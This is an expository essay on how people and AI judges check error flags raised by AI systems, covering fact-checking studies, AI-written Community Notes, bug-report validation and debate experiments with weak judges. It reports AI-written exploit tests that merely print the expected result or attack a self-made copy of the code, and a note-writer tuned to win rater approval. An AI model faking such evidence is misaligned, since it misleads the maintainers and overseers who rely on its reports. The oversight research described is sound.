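Tilman Bayer, who has made over 50,000 edits to Wikipedia, asked ChatGPT every day for a month in late 2025 to find an error in that day's featured article. Bayer then checked each alleged error and reported the results in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (2025). Checking some of them required no outside source. For example, one article put a place "5 miles (10 kilometres)" from the town of Thetford, but 5 miles is about 8 kilometres.

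Other flags led to sources that disagreed. The article on the actor Chris Pratt stated that *People* magazine had ranked him second on its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive. ChatGPT objected that the magazine names a single winner and doesn't rank the others. The magazine's own articles suggested that ChatGPT was probably right, but the news article that Wikipedia cited clearly supported the ranking, so Bayer left the flag undecided. Another article stated that Nizaa was the only Bantoid language that allows several suffixes on one verb. ChatGPT objected that Bantu languages, which are also Bantoid, do this routinely. The dispute arose because the article's source defined "Bantoid" differently from Wikipedia.

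### Retrieved passages and explanations

A checker can read the sources or, to save time, a model's account of them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in such accounts, so the results are useful mainly for showing how people responded when the model was wrong.

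Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. The first group had no help. The second saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked most relevant. The third saw ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation, based on the same ten paragraphs. The fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, and the fifth saw the paragraphs, the verdict and the explanation.

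The table shows the percentage of claims that people judged correctly, split by whether ChatGPT's verdict on the claim was right or wrong. The split also applies to the groups that did not see the verdict.

| Help | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |

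Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), and people took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations, compared with 2.5 with passages. But those who read explanations accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts. People without help saw no verdict, and their answers matched 51% of the wrong verdicts and 61% of the right ones. Explanations therefore raised agreement with right verdicts by 26 points and with wrong ones by 14.

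ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, so people would have done slightly better by accepting all of them than they did by reading the explanations and deciding for themselves. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said an explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and just trusted ChatGPT.

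Some of the verdicts called a claim true, so these percentages only approximate the acceptance rates for true and false flags. One published example is a false flag. The claim, deliberately worded oddly, was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then explained that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can reject that flag without any source because the explanation supports the claim, but would have no such clue if the explanation were wrong and consistent with the verdict. Contradictions like this between verdict and explanation accounted for about 41% of the cases in which people with only an explanation overruled a wrong verdict.

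Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for both sides made them less likely to follow a wrong verdict, but also less likely to reach the right answer when its single verdict was correct. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he was third when arguing for it. Readers could see that the two arguments conflicted but had no source to show which was right. In about 42% of cases, people said they chose the side that seemed more convincing.

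Some correct flags were hard to confirm because they were based on an absence of evidence. ChatGPT correctly rejected a claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times because the passages mentioned only some of the tours. One participant also found no mention of eleven tours but still judged the claim true. The passages did not directly contradict it, and a list of nine tours does not rule out others.

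Adding the passages to the explanation did not solve the problem. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they were probably reading the passages, yet they got only 43% right when ChatGPT was wrong. People with passages alone got 54% right, but with 16 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When the evidence is a click away

A larger experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. The system was wrong about half of the claims. Everyone saw the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents without leaving the page.

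The groups differed only in the explanation they received. One group of 69 received none, another group of 69 read an explanation of the verdict, and a third group of 70 read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation quoted the evidence. One claim, which the system classified as false, was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The explanation of the verdict quoted a passage stating that poorly placed windmills may never generate that much, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Participants could open the document and look for those words.

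For each claim, people chose either to use the system's prediction or to do more research. The table shows how often they used it.

| Explanation | Correct predictions used | Incorrect predictions used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the certainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups were small and not statistically significant, so explanations tied to the evidence did not measurably increase overreliance. However, the experiment was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a small one. People in all three groups could tell correct predictions from incorrect ones to some extent. About two-thirds of the predictions they chose to use were correct, compared with half of all predictions.

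Almost two-thirds of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite found that people followed links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time. Explanations led people to read less. Of those without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups.

### Why the two experiments differ

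Warren and colleagues suggest that their explanations made errors easier to notice because they pointed to specific parts of the evidence, whereas earlier systems gave general summaries. The documents were also easy to open. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole reason, because the last group in the experiment by Si and colleagues could also see the passages, and ChatGPT's explanation cited them.

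The two experiments also used different comparison groups. In the earlier one, only the people who received an explanation saw the system's verdict, so some of the overreliance may have come from the verdict itself. Warren and colleagues showed everyone the verdict, which isolates the effect of adding an explanation. Even without an explanation, people used 36% of the incorrect predictions.

Warren and colleagues also gave people an easier way to avoid accepting a wrong verdict, because they could ask for more research, whereas Si and colleagues made them answer true or false. Somebody who chose more research may have recognised the error or may just have been unsure, so people may not have caught every error among the 64% of incorrect predictions they did not use. Participants in one experiment had two documents to read, and those in the other had ten paragraphs averaging 188 words. Participants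 in the later experiment also had more reason to be suspicious, because the system was wrong half the time instead of about a fifth of the time.

In early trials, people had to decide whether each claim was true and had no time limit. They often read the evidence and ignored the system's verdict and explanation. To make people pay attention to the system, Warren and colleagues asked them to choose whether to use its prediction and gave them at most five minutes per claim. Evidently, some people will search the evidence themselves instead of checking the system's account of it if the evidence is short and close at hand.

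The experiment also left out much of the work of judging a source. Warren and colleagues removed the publishers' names and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants complained about this and tried to guess where the documents came from. Some put more trust in documents that contained statistics, although an unreliable source can supply statistics as easily as a reliable one.

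### True headlines labelled false

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports separately what happens when a system calls a true statement false, which neither of the previous experiments does. The researchers showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 political headlines, half of them true. They asked some people whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, and others also saw ChatGPT's answer about whether each one was likely to be true.

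The answers came from GPT-3.5 in early 2023, without web search:

| Headlines | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT thus flagged 22 headlines as false, 18 correctly and four wrongly. People who saw the wrong flags became 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the four true headlines (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 18.7). Belief in the two false headlines on which ChatGPT was unsure rose by about nine points. But DeVerna and colleagues report no significant change in belief in the 18 headlines that ChatGPT correctly flagged.

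The false flags therefore did measurable harm, while the true ones had no measurable benefit. Overall, ChatGPT's answers did not significantly change people's *discernment*, the share of true headlines they believed minus the share of false ones. The drop of 12.75 points does not measure how often people accepted false flags, because many may have disbelieved those headlines anyway. It is also an average over only four headlines.

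Another group saw fact checks written by the researchers, and this group's discernment rose by 18 points. These fact checks were always right and gave a clear verdict, some information about the publisher's reliability, and a few supporting details. The improvement came almost entirely from greater belief in true headlines. ChatGPT was right about only three of the true headlines, so the comparison does not show that people trust human fact-checkers more than machines. DeVerna and colleagues also did not tell participants that a person had written these fact checks, and they collected this group's data a year after the other groups'.

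True headlines are much more common than false ones outside the experiment, so most such flags there would be wrong. If 50 of 1,000 headlines were false, a system with ChatGPT's error rates would flag 45 of them and 190 true ones. Only 19% of its flags would be correct, compared with 82% in the experiment.

### Community Notes

On the social network X, thousands of people check claimed falsehoods every day. Volunteers write short notes, usually with a link to a source, on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. The system estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and shows a note publicly only if raters who normally disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to write notes, but people still rate them.

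For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one such program for three months from November 2025. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts. On a scale where "not helpful" is 0, "somewhat helpful" is 0.5 and "helpful" is 1, raters near the political centre gave human notes an average of about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.89.

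These scores measure perceived helpfulness rather than accuracy. The rule for showing a note also requires agreement across viewpoints, which does not establish accuracy either. The advantage of AI notes was about ten points among neutral and left-leaning raters but about one point among right-leaning raters. A note's accuracy does not depend on who rates it, so the ratings must reflect more than accuracy. A note can also go unshown because one side rejects a correct source, or be shown because both sides believe the same mistake.

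Raters' reasons are more informative. Among people who had reservations about a note, 24.0% marked the AI's notes as incorrect and 22.6% marked the human ones as incorrect, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters more often credited the AI with good sources, but they also called its notes unnecessary more often, 36.6% of the time compared with 25.7%. This often happened when the AI had taken a joke, satire or a personal opinion for a factual claim. Such a note may be accurate in every detail and still be a false flag, like a code-review comment that objects to a deliberate choice. Raters have to understand the post to reject such a note, because checking sources won't reveal the problem.

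The AI's advantage was largest on posts about health, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, and there was little or none on posts with AI-generated content. Li and Bakker point out that health claims can be checked against well-established authorities, whereas recognising a generated image often takes special tools that their program lacked. Raters may also agree more easily on which sources to believe about health.

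By June 2026, a program run by X's Community Notes team was writing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed publicly, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The team trained one of the program's two writing models on what people had found helpful. The program drafts several notes, keeps the ones that other models predict raters will like, and deletes a published note if its early ratings look bad.

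This makes ratings less useful as a test of whether the notes are true. The program selects for raters' approval, as in the problem that Wentworth derives from Goodhart's law, so a highly rated note could be right or could resemble notes people have liked. Some of the filters do check evidence. For posts with pictures or video, one filter compares the post with screenshots of the cited pages and rejects a note if, for example, the source does not contain the picture that, according to the note, was taken out of context.

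Miller and colleagues cite an independent study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. That study measured truth, but it appeared in 2024, before AI programs could write notes, and covered a topic with unusually strong sources. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), which examines notes that AI revises after people comment on them, again evaluates them by the helpfulness score and by how quickly raters reach a decision. A better test would take a random sample of AI notes, both shown and rejected, and have specialists check each against its sources without seeing the ratings.

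### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Some flags can be checked without deciding which source to trust. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system called CLAIRE that looks for contradictory statements in Wikipedia. In one example, an article dates the creation of a French noble title, the duchy of Châtellerault, to 1515, while a table elsewhere puts it 23 years earlier. A checker who sees both passages can confirm the contradiction at once, but an editor still has to consult historical sources to find out which date is wrong.

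Ruling out any contradiction took much more reading. People labelling the researchers' test set looked at an average of 21 passages before calling a statement consistent, and even then they could not be certain.

Semnani and colleagues noticed in early trials that people were generally good at recognising contradictions but had trouble finding the relevant pages. They then tested eight experienced editors, who spent 30 minutes on one article with CLAIRE's flags and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they wanted, including search engines and chatbots. The editors identified 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE. Because the time limits were equal, this is good evidence that flags save work. But the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, and the number of inconsistencies identified does not measure how reliably editors rejected false flags.

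False flags were common when the researchers applied CLAIRE to 700 randomly chosen statements. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 (52%). The Signpost (2025), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors, noted that the browser extension from the experiment did not seem to be publicly available, so there is no record of how editors respond to its flags in everyday work.

Bayer's month of checking comes closer to measuring truth, because the question each time was whether the article was wrong. ChatGPT correctly identified at least one error in 28 of the 31 articles. The published verdicts on the first 30 articles cover 55 alleged errors, of which Bayer agreed with 37, rejected 13, left four undecided and found one inapplicable. No second person checked these verdicts, so the 67% that Bayer accepted is only an estimate of the share of alleged errors that were real.

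Several of the rejected flags were easy to dismiss because ChatGPT had misread the page, such as when it reported missing words that were there. Rejecting others required knowledge or access to sources that ChatGPT lacked. It called "Knight Commander's Cross" a mistranslation of a German honour, but Bayer found that the German government uses that name in English. It cited the ancient historian Polybius to dispute a date in the article on the siege of Tunis, but a modern book that it probably could not read supported the article.

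Nobody searched the same articles without ChatGPT's help, but the history of some errors shows how long readers can miss them. The wrong end date for a politician's term had been in one article for almost 13 years, although the correct date appeared elsewhere in it. The wrong number of floors for a New York skyscraper, apparently the result of vandalism, had gone uncorrected for five years. Another error had escaped fewer readers, because someone had introduced it only a week before the article appeared on the main page.

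Some flags remained unresolved even though Bayer often spent considerable time learning about the topic first. One article gave 2000 as the year the red-billed quelea, a small African bird, reached the island of Réunion. ChatGPT's correction gave November 2002 as the date of the first documented sighting. One of ChatGPT's own sources mentioned a colony there in 2001, so the correction was wrong, but the article's date could still be wrong. Bayer traced that date to an unsourced sentence that had read "in 2000-s" until a later editor changed it to "in 2000", as if fixing a typing error, but could not establish when the bird had arrived.

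## False flags that are hard to refute

A false flag can be hard to refute because the checker may have to show that no example of the claimed flaw exists, whereas a single example can be enough to confirm a true one.

### One input against two billion

The C function below calculates the cost of an order in cents. Lines 2 and 3 reject any price or quantity outside the permitted range.

```
1  int total_cents(int price, int quantity) {
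2      if (price < 0 || price > 30000) return -1;
3      if (quantity < 0 || quantity > 100000) return -1;
4      return price * quantity;
5  }
```

On most computers, an `int` in C can't hold a value above 2,147,483,647. A critic says that line 4 can overflow, meaning its result can exceed this limit. The flag is true, and a checker can prove it with one input by multiplying a price of 30,000 by a quantity of 100,000 to get 3,000,000,000.

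Now suppose that line 2 sets the maximum price at 20,000 and the critic makes the same claim. Trying a few orders can't refute it, because there are about two billion permitted pairs of price and quantity, and the claim could still be true of a pair the checker didn't try. The checker needs an argument that covers every pair, and here there is a short one. The product is largest when both numbers are at their maximum, and 20,000 times 100,000 is 2,000,000,000, just under the limit. A computer could also try every pair in seconds, but not if the function took two 64-bit numbers, which form more than 10^38 pairs.

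Checking the claim takes more work if line 2 is missing and another part of the program limits the price. The critic's claim is still one sentence long, but the checker has to find every caller of this function and make sure each one enforces the limit.

The logic puzzle 3-SAT has a precise version of this reversal. Suppose a solver says that no setting of the variables satisfies a formula, and a critic objects that one does. A single satisfying setting proves the critic right, but proving the critic wrong requires showing that every setting fails. No known form of proof for this is always short, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

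### Claims that a check is missing

Some false flags are easy to refute because the critic claims something is missing and the checker can find it. If a critic says that nothing limits the price, the checker can point to the limit in line 2.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models treat such claims. They paired real C and C++ functions that had security flaws with the versions in which developers had fixed them. They gave the models notes from a program-analysis tool, some of which they had falsified. In false alarms, they reported that the check added by the fix was missing, and in false assurances, that a flawed function contained the check it lacked.

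Deepseek-chat disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers and the false assurance in 28%. False alarms made it more accurate. It correctly cleared 79% of the fixed functions when the notes contained a false alarm, compared with 67% when the notes about the same operations were true, because it searched for the check and found it. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations.

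The gap arose mainly because the model often didn't check the assurances. When Liu and Gao told deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. But some of the gap remained. In 57 pairs of functions, it refuted every false alarm about 48 of the fixed versions and every false assurance about 36 of the flawed ones. This may be because it is harder to show that a check is absent. The model also rejected 45% of the tool's true concerns, so it was partly just sceptical of alarms.

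### Asking the critic for a witness

Software maintainers can avoid having to prove that nothing is wrong by acting only on flags that come with a witness. A critic who says that the function can overflow must then name a price and quantity that cause it. Without such a rule, false reports can take up much of the maintainers' time. Agarwal (2026) notes in *Refute-or-Promote* that this burden led the makers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, to stop paying for bug reports.

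*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies this rule. One AI agent compares a bug report with the code, and a second tries to write a test that triggers the bug. A third reruns the test in a fresh environment, without seeing the second agent's reasoning. If the system cannot produce a convincing test, it discards the report. Zhao and colleagues assume that a valid test shows a report is true but that the lack of one doesn't show it is false, and they don't try to prove that a bug is absent.

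The researchers compared AnyPoC with two ordinary coding agents on 96 true and 96 false reports about large programs such as Firefox and SQLite. They ran AnyPoC once with each agent's model and inspected every test by hand.

| System | True reports, valid test | True reports, invalid test | True reports, no test | False reports, invalid test | False reports, no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 51 | 2 | 92 | 4 |
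| AnyPoC with the same model | 62 | 6 | 28 | 14 | 82 |
| Codex | 47 | 40 | 9 | 82 | 14 |
| AnyPoC with the same model | 61 | 2 | 33 | 4 | 92 |

Claude Code produced a supposed test for 94 of the true reports and 92 of the false ones, so the presence of a test was almost no evidence that the bug was real. *PoC-Gym* (2026), a study of AI-written attacks on known vulnerabilities, describes several ways such a test can be worthless. It may just print the result that a successful attack would produce, attack a copy of the vulnerable code that the model wrote itself, or use the software in a normal, permitted way and present the outcome as an attack. A test makes a report easier to check only if the checker can tell that it exercises the real program.

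AnyPoC was much more selective, but the comparison favours it somewhat because half of the false reports were ones it had already rejected in earlier use. The other 48 came from people, and AnyPoC rejected 40 or 47 of them, depending on the model. The extra work roughly doubled the cost per report, from $2.42 to $5.02 with Claude's model.

The rule also rejects reports of real bugs. AnyPoC found no valid test for about a third of the true reports, and for about half of the true ones written by people. *Ulysses* (2026), which describes a system for producing such tests for web applications, estimates that roughly half of a sample of published vulnerability notices lacked one. Someone might still write the missing tests, but a maintainer who required them from the start would have rejected these reports.

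A flaw can also seem harmless because the first input found to trigger it is impractical. Agarwal spent a month using AI agents to look for defects in widely used software. One candidate was an overflow in lcms2, a library that manages colours in images. The reviewing agents all rejected it because the smallest known trigger was 174 megabytes and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver it. Another agent then searched for other triggers and found one of only 4.8 kilobytes. The overflow is now a publicly listed vulnerability.

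### Judging assertions about code

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a condition that should hold, such as "the result is sorted", is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers whether assertions written by a language model correctly described what short functions did. The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

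One function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. An incorrect assertion about it doesn't account for repeats in the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion expects [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who judged this assertion rejected it, while 92% accepted a correct assertion about the same function. Anyone given those two lists as a counterexample could have confirmed the error in seconds.

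Assertions describe what code does and don't claim that it contains a flaw, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about flags. A single input can also refute an incorrect assertion, because an assertion covers every permitted input, whereas refuting a false claim of overflow takes an argument about all inputs. The programmers did badly even though they needed only one counterexample, probably because they had to think of it themselves.

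Kaufman and Murali also had ten other programmers talk through their reasoning. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example that it failed, and in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm a suspicion they already had. In the main experiment, correctly rejecting an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while wrongly accepting one took 97. If people test a claim mainly when it already looks wrong, plausible false flags may be accepted in the same way.

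The gap between correct and incorrect assertions surprised the researchers, who had designed the experiment to test whether written explanations help (overall, they didn't). The gap also varied greatly between functions. For `match_parens`, 82% of programmers rejected the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one.

### Invalid comments and correct designs

*CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a task closer to checking flags. It contains 1,199 review comments on changes to Python projects, 764 of them valid and 435 invalid. Only 65 of the invalid comments were real mistakes by human reviewers. The researchers made the other 370 by altering valid comments. They reversed a statement in 130, named the wrong piece of code in 88, and attached 152 to the wrong place in the change.

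The models could search the project's code before deciding whether a comment was valid. The test used 229 valid comments and 130 invalid ones.

| Model | Valid comments accepted | Invalid comments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 99% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 99% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88% | 2% |

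Sentinel is the Qwen model in the last row after Pan and colleagues trained it to gather evidence from a project's code. GPT-5.5 judged 65.5% of the comments correctly, barely more than the 63.8% it would have scored by accepting them all.

These low rejection rates don't show that every invalid comment was hard to refute. In one case, the researchers changed "These imports are not used" to "These imports are used", which a reader can disprove by searching the file. A comment attached to the wrong place may still be true of the code it originally described, so a model that accepts it may have overlooked the location without believing in a flaw that doesn't exist.

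The hardware reviewers that Mahmud tested had to decide whether a design was faulty without any comments to judge. Like CriticGPT, they produced many false flags. Across 12 models, they rejected correct designs 325 times and passed faulty ones 59 times, out of 1,368 designs of each kind. Individual models rejected between 1.8% and 58.8% of the correct designs.

Some of their objections were easy to refute with a test. One design shifts a 4-bit number left and stores the result in eight bits. Gemini 3.8 Flash objected, with 98% confidence, that the shift would cut the result to four bits. But in Verilog, the language of these designs, the width of the destination determines the width of the calculation. Shifting binary 1000 left by one place gives 16 in eight bits and 0 in four, so simulating this one input refutes the objection.

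Other objections relied on invented requirements, such as how quickly a circuit must respond or how it should reset. A simulation can show how the circuit resets but not whether the specification requires something else. To reject such an objection, a person has to read the whole specification and confirm that the requirement isn't there.

Asking GPT-4.1 to trace the circuit step by step and give its reason before its verdict cut its rejections of correct designs from 59% to 19%, but raised the share of faulty designs it passed from 2% to 9%. Asking three other models five times each and taking each model's majority verdict did not help, because all five verdicts were the same in 93–94% of cases.

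### The vulnerability that OpenSSL did not have

Agreement among many AI reviewers misled Agarwal too. In a campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, more than 80 agents endorsed a vulnerability that did not exist. Ten of them had the job of reviewing it, including an arbiter that ran on a more capable model, and all ten endorsed it.

The claim concerned a known type of attack named after the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher. Encryption adds filler, called padding, to the data in a fixed format. An attacker intercepts an encrypted message and sends altered versions of it to the recipient's software. If the software reacts differently when the decrypted padding has the wrong format, the attacker can learn a little from each reaction and eventually recover the secret. The agents concluded that OpenSSL's code for a common format of encrypted messages revealed whether the padding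 was correct.

Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. OpenSSL returned identical values for the two cases that involved a wrong key, so the attacker could not tell them apart.

The agents all wrongly assumed that valid padding means the software has recovered the real key. This is true of the original message, but an altered message that happens to have valid padding yields a wrong key. The wrong key then fails a later check, and the result looks the same as for invalid padding.

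The explanation of the agents' mistake applies to altered messages in general, while the test covered only three cases. Those three were enough to refute the flag because it implied a specific result, that two responses would differ. They could not have refuted a vaguer claim that this part of OpenSSL leaks information somehow, for instance through small differences in response time. A checker can therefore make a false flag easier to refute by asking the critic exactly what should happen if the claim is true.

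Agarwal made testing compulsory after this failure. In a later campaign on the wolfSSL encryption library, a test wrongly confirmed a leak because it had detected its own calculation rather than the library's. Agarwal ran all these campaigns alone, and nobody has replicated them, so they are useful as examples but don't give reliable error rates.

### Disputes that a test cannot settle

Even a valid test may not settle how severe a flaw is. It can show that a program crashes on some input, but an attacker may have no way to deliver that input. In Agarwal's campaigns, agents assigned to challenge severity scores lowered them in eight of nine cases. OpenSSL's developers accepted one of the reported problems as a security fix but did not list it as a vulnerability, because nobody had identified a way to trigger it remotely.

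A checker may also lack the right context. Pan and colleagues describe an agent judging the comment "Unused import". The agent was about to reject the comment because it could not find the import, but it had searched the old version of the file, and the change under review added the import. Zhao and colleagues describe a report that the software Wasmtime broke a rule of the programming language Rust by copying zero bytes from an empty address. The code did make such a copy, and an agent rejected the report only after comparing two versions of Rust's documentation and finding that the rule had changed.

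Whether behaviour is a flaw can depend on what the developers intended. Two of the bug reports that Zhao and colleagues submitted described behaviour that the developers considered correct, although the reports prompted them to improve the documentation. Agarwal's agents confirmed a supposed defect in the standard that defines the C++ programming language, but it turned out to be a deliberate decision, recorded only in a list of changes between versions of a proposal. Pan and colleagues cite a study of CodeRabbit, an AI review tool, in which developers rejected 56.3% of its reviews. The main reasons included conflict with the developers' intentions, false alarms, and suggestions that were redundant or out of scope.

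Tests can be wrong. Mahmud found six supposedly faulty hardware designs that failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Three had the same logic as the correct version but included a short delay, so their output arrived too late for the test. Before Mahmud removed these six designs, they accounted for half of the bugs that the models appeared to miss.

In another case, all 12 models rejected a design that had passed its tests. Mahmud found that the models had read the specification correctly and that the design departed from it for one combination of inputs. A simulation can show what the design does with those inputs, but somebody still has to decide whether to correct the design or the specification.

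## Flags accepted on trust

Checkers accept some false flags because refuting them takes a lot of work. They accept others, and reject some true flags, because they never test a claim that would have taken a minute to settle.

A checker can test a flag by inspecting what it is about, such as by running the input, reading the line or opening the source, or can treat it as testimony and rely on who raised it, how sure they sound, or whether others agree. The function that averages exam scores fails on the input [-1, -1]. Suppose a colleague says so, but also wrongly says that it fails on [-1, 0]. Line 2 keeps the 0, so the function returns 0 without an error. A checker who traces both inputs through the code accepts the first claim and rejects the second, while one who relies on the colleague's reputation accepts both.

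Accepting a critic's flags on trust can be reasonable. If 95% of the flags are true, accepting them all gives 95% precision. But precision then depends entirely on the critic, and the checker won't notice if the critic gets worse. Readers in the experiment by Si and colleagues had this problem and often accepted convincing but wrong explanations.

### Stronger critics and weaker judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for both behaviours in language models. A stronger model answered 976 competitive-programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A weaker model, which always saw the problem and the answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. In "consultancy", the stronger model also argued for its answer. In "debate", a second copy of the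 stronger model joined in as a critic and gave reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the answer.

The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one with correct answers as the positive class and the other with wrong answers. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 75% and its F1 for correct answers is 0.86, but its F1 for wrong answers is 0 because it caught none. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.43.

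| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge verified, seeing only the answer | Judge verified, also seeing the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 78% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 94% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 67% | 16% |
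| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61% | 25% |

The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the code. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges checked less often once a critic had given an opinion. When they saw the full speeches, the share fell from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss and from 67% to 53% for the smallest Qwen judge.

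Claude Opus decided from the transcripts whether a judge had done its own checking, and no person reviewed its labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the fall from 67% to 16% is far larger than the sampling error.

It is less clear that the lack of checking caused the poor results. In the same two pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so even a careful judge had less to gain from it. In the three successful pairings, the judges scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, which is the score they would have got by copying its verdicts. Only the transcripts suggest that they did more than copy.

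Copying the critic's verdict would often have given the right judgment. According to the published counts, when Gemini disagreed with an answer, the answer was wrong 97% of the time. The figure was 83% for gpt-oss, but only 67% for the smaller Qwen critic.

The gain also depends on how good the judge is without help. For the larger Qwen pairing, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, and to 3.3 when they kept the original instructions but used a judge as large as the critic. Both changes improved the judge's performance in consultancy but barely changed it in debate.

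### One objection checked and another dismissed

One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The proposed program first rejected impossible totals, but it set the minimum at n instead of 2n − 1. The total must be at least 2n − 1 because the top node's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one.

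Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, ticked them off in a table, and accepted the program. When a critic objected that the minimum was 2n − 1, the judge worked out the bound again and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program outputs "Yes" and builds a tree with the wrong total, so the judge rejected it.

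It was right not to accept everything the critic said. The critic had initially tried n = 2 and s = 2 and counted the program's "Yes" as correct, although a tree with two nodes has a total of 3.

In the other case, a program had to calculate the smallest number of grid points to block for a given n. For n = 0 the right answer is 1. The program was:

```
m = 1
while m < n: m <<= 1
print(4 * m)
```

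The critic correctly objected that the program fails for n = 0, although the program prints 4, not 0 as the critic said. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table stating that the program handles n = 0 separately and prints 1, but the program has no such special case. The judge dismissed the objection with 99% confidence, despite instructions to trace the code on any disputed input.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an informal account of the work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes this judge as reconciling testimony when it should have checked claims against the code. A reader who didn't compare the table with the three lines of code could easily have mistaken it for a check. Better judges also failed to check claims. In another case, the larger Qwen judge rejected a correct program because of a claimed bug that the preceding line of code prevents.

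All the judges in these experiments were language models. The results show that a judge can be given a correct, easily tested objection and still not test it, but they don't show how often people do the same.

### People judging debates about stories

Researchers had already tested opposing arguments on people, mostly with multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories. The early results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers argued for a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, supporting each argument with up to three quotations. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could consult the whole story, which was about 5,000 words long. They did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and worst when they had only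 the story.

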